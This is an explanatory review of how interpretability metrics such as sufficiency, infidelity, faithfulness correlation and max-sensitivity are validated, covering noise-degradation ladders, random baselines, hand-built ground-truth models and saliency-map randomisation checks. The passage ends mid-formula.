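# Validating interpretability metrics: noise tests, random baselines and known mechanisms

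## What it takes to check an interpretability metric

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic, are set by automatic training rather than by a programmer, so nobody can read the network's reasoning off its code. Researchers instead build procedures that produce explanations, and since two procedures often explain the same output differently, they also build metrics to score the explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that introduce or use such metrics and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Researchers have done much less work on whether the scores mean anything.

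### One sentence, four explanations, two metrics

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) took a film review from a standard test set, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and gave it to a small network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. They then used four interpretability methods to score how much each word mattered to the result. Word omission deletes each word in turn and records how far the network's probability for its label drops. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on altered versions of the sentence and uses the coefficients as importance scores. The other two methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word.

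Chan and colleagues then scored the four explanations with several metrics, including *sufficiency* and a label-flip metric. Sufficiency is the drop in the network's confidence when only the top-ranked words are kept. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the score is 0.05. The flip metric is the fraction of words that must be deleted, starting from the top of the ranking, before the label changes. Deleting two words out of nine would give 0.22. Lower is better on both metrics. Word omission ranked first and LIME last on sufficiency, but the two swapped places on the flip metric.

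To know which explanation to trust, one has to know which metric to trust, and that takes an experiment on the metrics. An *interpretability method*, such as LIME, produces an explanation. An *interpretability metric*, such as sufficiency, scores it. A *validation design* is an experiment that tests whether the metric measures what its designers intended; some researchers call this meta-evaluation. These three levels are easy to confuse because a bad result can have several causes. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks odd, a human cannot tell whether the method failed or the network reasons oddly. When an explanation scores low, the metric may also be at fault.

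### What the metrics score

The film-review explanations are examples of *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. Other methods use the network's internal *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the network processes an input. The usual way to find out what a piece of the network contributes is *ablation*, which means replacing the piece's output with zero, an average, or the value it takes on another input, and observing the effects downstream.

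Replacing a component's activations with those from another input is also called patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activations from the Italy run into the France run moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that differs between the prompts. The test can't detect information they share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

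A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out some behaviour. The best-known example continues repeated sequences, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer model, one component adds information to each position about the token before it, and a second uses that information to find what followed B last time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a circuit necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Real circuits are seldom sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and by their account a typical one explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

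Single units work poorly in such explanations because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network meant to address this problem. It reconstructs one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary it learned in training. Researchers hope that each direction represents one concept. They also call these directions "features", which is confusing because in "feature attribution" the word means a piece of the input.

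Most of the metrics aim to measure *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation the model performs. This is separate from whether a person finds the explanation convincing. Faithfulness is also less precisely defined than it sounds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria are sufficiency and its counterpart, comprehensiveness, which measures how much confidence the model loses when the top words are deleted.

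Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite results for the same explanation even when both metrics work correctly. Suppose a network classifies a review as positive whenever it contains "amazingly" or "well". For a review that contains both words, an explanation selects only "well". Keeping only "well" leaves the classification unchanged, so the explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score. Deleting only "well" also leaves it unchanged, because "amazingly" remains, so the explanation gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score. Sufficiency tests whether the selected word is enough for the classification, and comprehensiveness tests whether it is necessary. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which of these to measure. A validation study therefore has to specify what a metric is meant to measure before it can judge whether the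 metric fails.

Both metrics also rely only on the network's outputs for edited sentences. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that two models can behave identically while relying on very different internal mechanisms. If their outputs also match on the edited sentences, a metric that uses only outputs has to give an explanation the same score for both models. That may be fine for a claim about which words matter, but it is a serious limit for a claim about mechanism.

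### Reliable is not the same as valid

Researchers can't check an interpretability metric on a trained language model by comparing its scores with the truth, because nobody knows the model's full mechanism. If somebody did, there would be little need for the metric. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. Experimenters can check a network's predictions against labels, but they have no comparable reference for its explanations, so any score computed from an explanation is uncertain too.

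Anyone can test a metric's *reliability* without knowing the correct explanation, by repeating the measurement under the same conditions and checking whether the score stays the same. But people actually want *validity*, which means that the score rises and falls with the quality of the explanation. Reliability doesn't establish validity. For example, a metric that counted the letters in the highlighted words would be perfectly reliable but carry no information about the network. Reliability is still worth testing, because a score that varies widely between reruns cannot closely track the quality of the explanation.

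Lee and colleagues give an example in which a repeatable score can't show which of two labels for a neuron is right. A translation model has one neuron that makes it choose the masculine article in Spanish. In the toy training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. One researcher labels the neuron "doctor" and suspects the model of bias, while another labels it "male" and sees nothing wrong. Both labels predict the neuron's activity on that data equally well, so they get the same score on every rerun. Separating them requires a case the data lacks, such as a sentence about a female doctor or a male plumber.

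Recent work mostly treats stability and validity as separate properties. Barez and colleagues list stability across random seeds and causal validity as separate dimensions of evaluation, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests a suite of SAE metrics for noise between reruns separately from correlation with ground truth. Inferring validity from stability is still tempting enough that *XAI-Refine* (2026), a paper on predicting age from brain data, explicitly warns that agreement across seeds does not make an explanation accurate.

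### Diagnosticity

Validity needs a number if metrics are to be compared, and the simplest candidate comes from Chan and colleagues. Take two explanations, u and v, of the same output, where u is known to be the more faithful. The *diagnosticity* of a metric is the probability that it agrees:

D = P(metric prefers u over v, given that u is better than v)

"Prefers" means that the metric gives u the better score. Suppose an experimenter has ten such pairs, and the metric prefers the better explanation in seven, prefers the worse one in two and ties on the last. Then D = 7/10 = 0.7, because the tie counts as a miss. Ten pairs are far too few, since random guessing would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Chan and colleagues used 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and network, which reduces the sampling error to roughly half a percentage point.

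The condition after "given that" is hard to meet. Testing a metric requires pairs of explanations in a known order, but metrics need testing because there is no agreed way to order explanations. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox and instead use pairs that are very probably in the right order. They show that if the chance of a wrongly ordered pair is ε, the estimate of D is off by at most ε, so one bad pair in twenty shifts the estimate by at most five percentage points. In each of their pairs, the explanation presumed better came from a real method, such as LIME or word omission, and the other assigned a random number to each word.

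On film reviews, with the same kind of network as in the cop-story example, sufficiency reached 71.5% and the flip metric 63.8%. That is some reason to prefer sufficiency in general, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over the cop story. The experiment compared real methods with random numbers, while the cop story requires a choice between two real methods, LIME and word omission. A metric could be good at the first task and still be poor at the second.

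The way these pairs were made may also have favoured comprehensiveness, which had the highest average, 76.7% with the language model BERT and 75.5% with the smaller network. Comprehensiveness scores an explanation by deleting its top words and measuring how far the probability falls, and word omission picks its top words in nearly the same way. Some of the lead may come from this similarity rather than from measuring faithfulness better, but it cannot account for the whole result, because word omission was only one of six method variants behind the pairs. Chan and colleagues also never measured ε. They argued that it should be small because real methods use the network and random numbers do not.

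Low scores also need careful interpretation. A metric that only checks whether deleting the top word flips the label scored 8.1% with BERT, far below the 50% of a coin toss. Deleting one word seldom flips the label, so most pairs tied, and the metric rarely ranked the wrong explanation higher.

Many validation designs estimate diagnosticity, or something close to it, but they get their pairs of better and worse explanations in different ways, and the choice matters a great deal. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) makes its worse explanations by adding more and more noise to good ones. It finds a metric that does well on this test but prefers an explanation whose values have been shuffled over the original. For circuits, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edits reference circuits to make rivals of the same size, and shows that a faithfulness score can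 favour the circuit that behaves worse on new data.

### What an experimenter can know by construction

If we can't know the truth about a trained model, we can set up a test in which part of the truth is known because the experimenter put it there. The easiest part to know is which of two explanations is better, since a damaged copy of a good explanation should be worse than the original. The next easiest is that a network has learned nothing. Resetting a network's weights to random numbers erases what it learned in training, so a metric is suspect if it still gives a top score to an explanation of what the network learned.

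An experimenter can also design the data so that the features that determine the right answer are known. Or they can build a network whose circuit is known, by writing its weights by hand or by compiling a short program into a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Finally, they can edit a trained language model so that a particular answer has a known reason. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses this last method. In its example, a model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because she is a singer, so a faithful explanation of the answer has to mention that reason.

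Knowledge of the data is the most likely of these to mislead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays, some of them from a specialised cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. Both the stamp and the tumour predict cancer. The experimenter knows that both are in the data, but not which one the network uses, so an explanation that highlights only the stamp might be right or wrong. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the ground truth about what produced the labels from the ground truth about what drives the model's prediction, which is the one that matters for faithfulness.

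Some benchmarks have wrongly assumed which features a network uses. An earlier one paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that always matched the animal, and assumed that a correct explanation must highlight the background alone. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it did well with either the background or the animal alone, so the benchmark's ground truth was invalid. High accuracy doesn't show which features a network uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to 100% accuracy on images with meaningful objects in the centre and at the edge, but it ignored the ones in the centre.

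Zhou and colleagues fix this by making the watermark the only feature that predicts the label. They reassign the labels by coin toss, so that the original content of an image predicts nothing, and then add a watermark to the images labeled positive. A network that now scores well above 50% on new images must be using the watermark, but it may be responding to the *absence* of a mark. If positives carry one at the top and negatives one at the bottom, the top edge alone is enough to classify both, so an explanation that highlights an empty top edge can be correct.

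Zhang and colleagues go further and set the weights by hand, building a 17-layer network that counts pixels of chosen colours and reports the most common one. The experimenter therefore knows what the network uses for any input. But because the network wasn't trained, an attribution method that succeeds on it may not succeed on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore count failure against a method but treat success as only weak evidence for it.

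## Adding noise to explanations

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Jacob Selbæk and Hugo Hammer tested six metrics on deliberately damaged explanations. Their models predict outcomes from tables of data, such as the chemistry of wines or the records of heart patients. Each explanation is a set of curves, one for each input feature. In a model that predicts whether a wine is good, the curve for alcohol might be −0.1 at low alcohol, 0 at medium and +0.1 at high. Each number is the amount by which that alcohol level moves the predicted probability from its average.

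The curves come from four interpretability methods. Partial dependence plots set a feature to each value in turn and average the model's predictions. Accumulated local effects add up small changes in the prediction within narrow ranges of the feature. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. LIME fits simple linear models, as in the film-review example. Since SHAP and LIME explain single cases, Selbæk and Hammer average the attributions within each of about 20 ranges of a feature to get a curve.

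### The degradation ladder

Selbæk and Hammer make four damaged copies of each explanation. They add Gaussian noise to three, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's amplitude (the standard deviation of its values). The fourth is a permuted copy, which keeps the values but shuffles their positions, so the alcohol curve might become +0.1, −0.1, 0. Together with the intact curve, these copies form a series of decreasing quality.

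A noisy copy of a curve has a higher expected error than the original, whatever the model does. If the original's average squared error is e, adding independent noise with mean zero and variance v raises the expected error to e + v, whether the curve is good or bad. Permutation doesn't guarantee a higher error, because shuffling a curve that pointed the wrong way would improve it.

Placing the permuted copy at the bottom is also debatable. Measured by squared distance, a shuffled curve is on average as far from the original as a copy with noise of 1.4 amplitudes, so it is closer than the noisiest copy. This doesn't affect the results, because every comparison is between a damaged copy and the intact curve.

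Selbæk and Hammer trained four types of model (random forests, gradient boosting, small neural networks and support vector machines) on each of 13 real datasets. The datasets had 270 to 8,192 rows and 5 to 57 features after encoding. Selbæk and Hammer repeated the training over 20 random splits into training and test data. With four explanation methods, that gives 320 comparisons per dataset at each level of damage. They estimated a metric's diagnosticity as the share of comparisons in which it gave the intact explanation the better score, averaged over the datasets. Random guessing would get 0.5.

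### Six metrics on the ladder

The metrics measure quite different things:

- *Faithfulness correlation* replaces a random subset of the features with their averages and records how far the model's output falls. It compares this fall with the sum of the attributions for those features. The score is the correlation between the two over 50 subsets.
- *Infidelity* changes the features by small random amounts and multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature. The score is the average squared gap between the total and the actual change in output, so lower is better.
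- *Max-sensitivity* is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves slightly: the maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over inputs y within a small radius of x, where Φ(x) is the explanation for x. Lower is better. Researchers estimate it from a sample of random changes, as in *DocXEval* (2026), a recent benchmark for models that read documents.
- *Complexity* is the entropy of the attributions, −Σ p ln p, where p is a feature's share of the total absolute attribution. Lower is better, on the view that a good explanation names few features.
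- *Sparseness* is the Gini index of the attributions, which is 0 when all features get equal amounts and rises as a few features take most of the total. Higher is better.
- Selbæk and Hammer's own metric uses the explanation to rebuild the model. It reads each curve at the values of a new case, adds up the readings, and compares the sums with the model's predictions. The score is R²: 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average prediction.

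| Damage | Faithfulness correlation | Selbæk and Hammer's R² | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity | Sparseness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.5 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.757 | 0.368 | 0.341 |
| Noise 1 | 0.987 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.887 | 0.361 | 0.333 |
| Noise 2 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.364 | 0.338 |
| Permuted | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.347 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Mean | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.738 | 0.346 | 0.324 |

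The difference between the two best metrics isn't statistically significant over 13 datasets (p = 0.37), and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim their metric is better. Their R² scores confirm that the permuted copies were usually worse. After permutation, the average R² fell from 0.702 to −0.654 for partial dependence curves and from 0.798 to −0.416 for SHAP.

### Why infidelity prefers shuffled curves

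Infidelity detects noise fairly well, yet it prefers the permuted explanation to the intact one about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer put this down to the metric being largely a test of magnitude, and some algebra shows how. Suppose the random changes are independent, equally large, and small enough that the output responds in a straight line, with slope g for a given feature. If a is that feature's attribution, infidelity is then proportional to

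Σ(a − g)² = Σa² − 2Σag + Σg²

The first term depends only on the size of the attributions, the last depends only on the model, and the middle term connects the two. Noise of half an amplitude raises the average of a² by 25%, one amplitude doubles it, and two amplitudes multiply it by five. Infidelity gets worse each time, which fits its rising success across the noisy copies. Permutation leaves the average size roughly unchanged, which removes the main difference that the metric detects.

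Losing the clue would explain a score near 0.5, but the score was 0.347. Something must make the intact curve look worse, and Selbæk and Hammer don't say what. One possible cause is the middle term. Many effects rise steeply and then level off, so their curves are steepest where the attributions are negative. This makes ag negative on average, which raises infidelity. Shuffling the curve breaks the link between slope and attribution and lowers infidelity again.

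### Why complexity and sparseness point the wrong way

Complexity and sparseness fail the noise test at every noise level. Suppose two features matter equally and a correct explanation gives each an attribution of 1. Their shares are one half each, so the entropy is 0.69. Now let noise change the attributions to 1.8 and 0.6. The shares become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy falls to 0.56. Lower entropy means a better complexity score, so the noisy version scores better than the correct one. It also scores better on sparseness, because the Gini index rises from 0 to 0.25.

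The direction of this failure probably depends on the kind of noise. Selbæk and Hammer scale the noise to each curve, so a feature with a tiny effect gets tiny noise. Adding the same amount to every curve would have inflated the weak features' attributions and evened out the distribution, and both metrics might then have scored the intact version as better. Even so, neither would measure faithfulness to the model, because both are computed from the attributions alone.

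Neither metric's inventors proposed it as a measure of faithfulness, and a short explanation can be valuable in itself. But Selbæk and Hammer warn that when benchmarks list these scores beside faithfulness scores, readers will assume that a better score means a better explanation. In their data, better scores more often went with worse explanations.

### Passing without measuring faithfulness

Max-sensitivity ranks about 96% of the pairs correctly, but it measures stability. Its scores in the table hardly vary, even between the mildest noise and the strongest. This is probably because any independent noise makes a curve jagged, so that a small step in the input causes a large jump in the reading. Shuffling the values also makes the curve jagged.

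Max-sensitivity doesn't detect errors that vary smoothly. If every curve were turned upside down, so that alcohol appeared to lower the score when it raises it, max-sensitivity would stay the same, because flipping the sign of both readings doesn't change the distance between them. Flat lines at zero, which give no feature any importance, get a perfect result. Stability isn't always desirable either, because if a model's output jumps at some threshold, a faithful explanation may have to jump there too.

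In each of the 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and split, Selbæk and Hammer ranked the four explanation methods by each established metric and compared the ranking with the one from R². The average correlation was 0.452 for faithfulness correlation, 0.433 for infidelity and 0.035 for max-sensitivity, the last indistinguishable from zero. Infidelity's rankings of real methods were therefore much closer to those from R² than max-sensitivity's were, even though infidelity gives shuffled curves better scores and max-sensitivity did much better on the ladder.

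The low correlation doesn't prove that max-sensitivity picks the wrong method, because R² is not ground truth. R² adds up separate curves, so it doesn't measure how well an explanation describes interactions between features. Still, success on the ladder, like success against random attributions, doesn't show that a metric can be used to choose between two real methods such as SHAP and LIME.

### Disturbing the input or the model

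Selbæk and Hammer degrade only the explanation. MetaQuantus, an earlier and more general testing framework built by Hedström and colleagues in 2023, changes the input or the model and then computes a new explanation. One test adds noise to an image, and the other multiplies the network's weights by random numbers.

If the disturbance is too small to change the predicted class, the metric's scores should stay about the same, which Hedström and colleagues call *noise resilience*. If it is large enough to change the class, the scores should get worse, which they call *adversary reactivity*. They measure each property in two ways. One compares the distribution of scores before and after the disturbance. The other uses rankings to measure whether a small disturbance leaves the explanation methods in the same order and how often a large one lowers the score. The overall result is the average of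 the four numbers, and the best possible result is 1.

To check the framework, they invented two metrics that ignore the explanation. One always returns the same scores, and it got the maximum for noise resilience and zero for reactivity. The other draws random scores from one distribution before the disturbance and from another after it. It did well on only one of the four numbers, the one that is higher when a large disturbance changes the distribution of scores. Each metric failed at least one test, which is the argument for testing both properties.

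Averaging the four results hides some of this. A metric that never changes its scores gets 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average to 0.5. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, faithfulness correlation averaged 0.480. One of the best metrics on the ladder therefore has an average no better than that of a metric that ignores its input.

Sparseness scored 0.636 on the same images, so MetaQuantus ranks it well above faithfulness correlation, the reverse of the ladder's order. The two experiments differ in many ways, including their data, which are photographs in one and tables in the other. They also rest on different assumptions. Randomising a network's weights creates a different network, and the new explanation may describe that network accurately, in which case a sound faithfulness metric's score need not fall. Hedström and colleagues accept that the expected drop may not always occur in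 practice. Similarly, Selbæk and Hammer avoid adding noise to the data because it would change the correct explanation.

A poor reactivity score is therefore weaker evidence against a metric than a preference for shuffled curves. Hedström and colleagues present their framework as a test of reliability, not validity, but researchers still use it to choose metrics. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, applied both tests and noted that they require a lot of computation, since every disturbance means computing new explanations and scores.

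### Random attributions as the worse explanation

In 2022, Chan and colleagues compared real attributions with random numbers between 0 and 1, with no intermediate levels of noise. Their best metric, comprehensiveness, was right about 76% of the time, while faithfulness correlation was right 99.8% of the time on permuted curves.

Those figures aren't comparable, because Chan and colleagues judge explanations of one text at a time, while Selbæk and Hammer average the established metrics over 200 test cases before they compare two explanations. Averaging removes much of the chance variation, so a metric that is right three times in four on single cases could be right nearly always over 200.

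Permuted values also make a stricter test than fresh random numbers, because they keep the sizes that the real method produced. Random numbers between 0 and 1 are all positive and evenly spread, unlike most real attributions, so a metric that uses the sizes might respond to that difference. This can't have affected comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which use only how the attributions rank the words, but it could have affected two other metrics in the study that correlate the attributions with the model's probabilities.

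### Scoring a perfect explanation

All these designs compare scores with one another. Researchers can also give a metric an explanation known to be correct and check whether that explanation gets the top score. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) did this with decision trees in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, here about the brightness of single pixels, so anyone can see which pixels it used for a given image. The explanation consisted of the pixels on the image's path through the tree, each weighted by how well its question had sorted the training images into groups with similar labels.

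Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a decision tree on 50,000 images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, then used four metrics to score its explanations for 2,000 others. A perfect explanation should score 0 on infidelity and 1 on the other three metrics. Faithfulness correlation averaged 0.787. A similar metric that changes one region at a time averaged 0.775, and one that deletes regions in order of importance averaged 0.219. Infidelity averaged 6.0 and reached 481. With textured backgrounds, faithfulness correlation fell to 0.298 and average infidelity rose to about 86 million. They concluded that none of the four metrics was reliable enough for real use.

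The conclusion depends on whether a perfect explanation can get a perfect score, and sometimes it can't. For example, a decision tree might output 1 if two pixels are both bright and 0 otherwise. In an image where both are bright, darkening either pixel or both lowers the output by 1. Faithfulness correlation compares each change with the sum of the darkened pixels' attributions, and no pair of attributions can match all three changes. If the metric tries every subset of the two pixels, including the empty one, the best possible score is 0.82.

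A revised abstract of *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* fits this reading. It reports that faithfulness correlation and its close relative got perfect scores on linear models, where the effects of features add up. There is also reason to doubt the weights, because they describe how useful each question was across the training data, which may differ from its effect on a particular image.

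The fall from 0.787 to 0.298 is harder to dismiss. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute it to the edits that the metrics make. A black patch looks normal on a black background, but on a textured one it creates an image unlike anything in the training data, and the tree's response to it may mean little. However, the textured images also required a new tree, which could explain some of the fall.

Faithfulness correlation can score 0.980 on the ladder and still give a perfect explanation only 0.298, because the ladder tests the order of scores and the decision trees test their level. A metric may therefore be usable for comparing explanations of one model even when its value means little alone. Selbæk and Hammer cite the decision-tree study as evidence that such metrics fail to produce reliable rankings, but the study scored only one explanation per image and so didn't test rankings.

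The same distinction applies to max-sensitivity. In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) scored a decision tree's exact explanations and got a perfect 0.000. When they replaced the explanations with random noise, they expected a score of 1 but got 0.011. They concluded that the metric can't detect instability. On the ladder, this result would count as a success, because the random explanations scored worse than the exact ones.

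The 0.011 may also partly reflect the units. By the formula, two independent noise maps of 128 by 128 pixels differ by about 181, so something must have shrunk the result. The version of max-sensitivity in MetaQuantus divides by the magnitude of the input, which would give 0.011 for typical pixel values of about 130 on a scale of 0 to 255. Max-sensitivity has no natural upper limit, so a small value doesn't indicate stability unless the scale is known, a problem that comparing pairs avoids.

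### Errors that real methods make

Degrading explanations is easy because it requires no new model, and we know how the noisy copies should rank even if we don't know how the model works. The test is most conclusive when a metric fails it. Selbæk and Hammer argue that a metric that ranks a permuted explanation above an intact one isn't measuring faithfulness.

Passing the noise test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the errors of real methods are smoother and more systematic than random noise. LIME's fitting procedure pulls its coefficients towards zero, so its curves have roughly the right shape but are too flat. In Selbæk and Hammer's data, LIME's curves reach an R² of 0.540 before rescaling and 0.762 after. Faithfulness correlation, the top metric on the ladder, cannot detect a uniform error of this kind, because halving every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged.

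Partial dependence plots go wrong in another way when two features are correlated, such as height and weight. The method still evaluates the model on very tall people who weigh very little. The training data contains almost nobody like that, and the model's predictions for them can distort the whole curve. Neither kind of error looks like independent noise. A ladder could include flattened, inverted or smoothly distorted curves, and max-sensitivity would probably lose its high score on such a ladder.

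The noise could also be added in finer steps. *F-Fidelity* (2024), which proposes its own faithfulness metric, adds five levels of noise to heat maps from an image classifier and checks whether metrics rank all five in order. Under some settings, two older metrics didn't distinguish the two mildest levels. Selbæk and Hammer compare each damaged copy only with the intact one, so their results don't show whether a metric can distinguish a slightly damaged explanation from a badly damaged one. They also note that they damage the curves themselves, from which some of the metrics then derive their attributions. Damaging the attributions before turning them into curves might rank the metrics differently.

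## Randomising the model behind a saliency map

Noise tests damage the explanation and leave the model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, recomputed the explanation and checked whether it had changed. If an explanation stays the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it can't have described what the network learned.

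This test evaluates interpretability methods rather than metrics. But researchers have since used the number it produces, the similarity between the explanations before and after randomisation, to rank methods. That makes the number a metric, so it needs validating too.

The explanations were *saliency maps*, which are feature attributions for the pixels of an image, usually displayed as heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared several ways of making one:

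- The *gradient* map shows how steeply the score for a class rises or falls as each pixel changes.
- *Gradient × input* multiplies that slope by the pixel's own value.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the slopes on the way from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the pixel's difference from blank.
- *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- *Guided backpropagation* computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures.
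- *GradCAM* uses the gradient at a late layer, so its maps are coarse. *Guided GradCAM* multiplies them by the guided backpropagation map to add detail.

### Why a map should depend on the weights

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so the explanation is just the weights. If the weights are 3 and −1, replacing them with random values of 0.2 and 0.7 changes the explanation from (3, −1) to (0.2, 0.7). A method that gave the same explanation for both models would not help explain why they behave differently.

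Gradient × input gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂) for the same model. With the input (5, 0), the map is (15, 0) before randomisation and (1, 0) after it. The two maps look identical once each is rescaled for display. The second pixel is zero, so it gets no importance whatever its weight.

In *cascading* randomisation, Adebayo and colleagues reset the layers one after another, from the output to the input. They also reset single layers, leaving the rest intact, to see which layers a map depends on.

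Their other test randomises the data. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network can only memorise these labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps match those of a network trained on the true labels, the saliency method isn't explaining how images relate to labels.

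Adebayo and colleagues used several measures to compare two maps. Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels in each map by importance and correlates the two orders, using either signed attributions or their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, variance and covariance of small patches. Another measure compares the edges in the two maps. When the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, all the measures were within 0.002 of zero.

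### Which maps changed

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the weight randomisation test to Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and to smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or clothing. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, so those methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

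For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, it stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised. The two-input model shows how the input can still determine much of the picture after the weights change.

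Training on shuffled labels gave similar results. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. The digit also remained visible with integrated gradients, although many attributions changed sign.

### Edges without learning

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. They traced part of the resemblance to the architecture of image networks, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. This network applies the filter at each position in the image and adds up only the positive values.

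The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a uniform area, such as clear sky, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, only some are active, so the values differ. The outline therefore appears in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

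### When both networks should give the same map

The weight test assumes that the correct map changes when the weights do. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that on some tasks it may not. For example, an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained network and a random one both respond to it. The maps for both networks can therefore highlight the digit and look alike, even if the method works perfectly.

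In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learns, but also which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to consider several tasks to which an image x could belong, and to measure the effect of training as

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case in which the sum includes only ordinary tasks.

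Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which they knew the relevant part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify what had been added, if anything, and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object relevant to each network's task.

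They also put pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one of two groups. The network reached about 77% accuracy. The guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, since one case in which its map follows the weights is enough. They don't show that the method is safe to use on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely change when the weights are randomised. Yona and Greenfeld also show only example maps, without similarity scores, and only for guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. Both methods pass the revised test, and Yona and Greenfeld concede that it may be too weak to tell methods apart.

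### Noisy maps and intact layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) describe a different conflict, between cascading randomisation and a deletion test, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They ran both tests on three ImageNet classifiers. The deletion test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred patches, one after another, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on randomisation but clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on deletion. LRP works backwards from the output and divides the output's score among the inputs of each layer.

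Most of these researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result. Their main arguments are mathematical, though, and anyone can check them. One concerns noise. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

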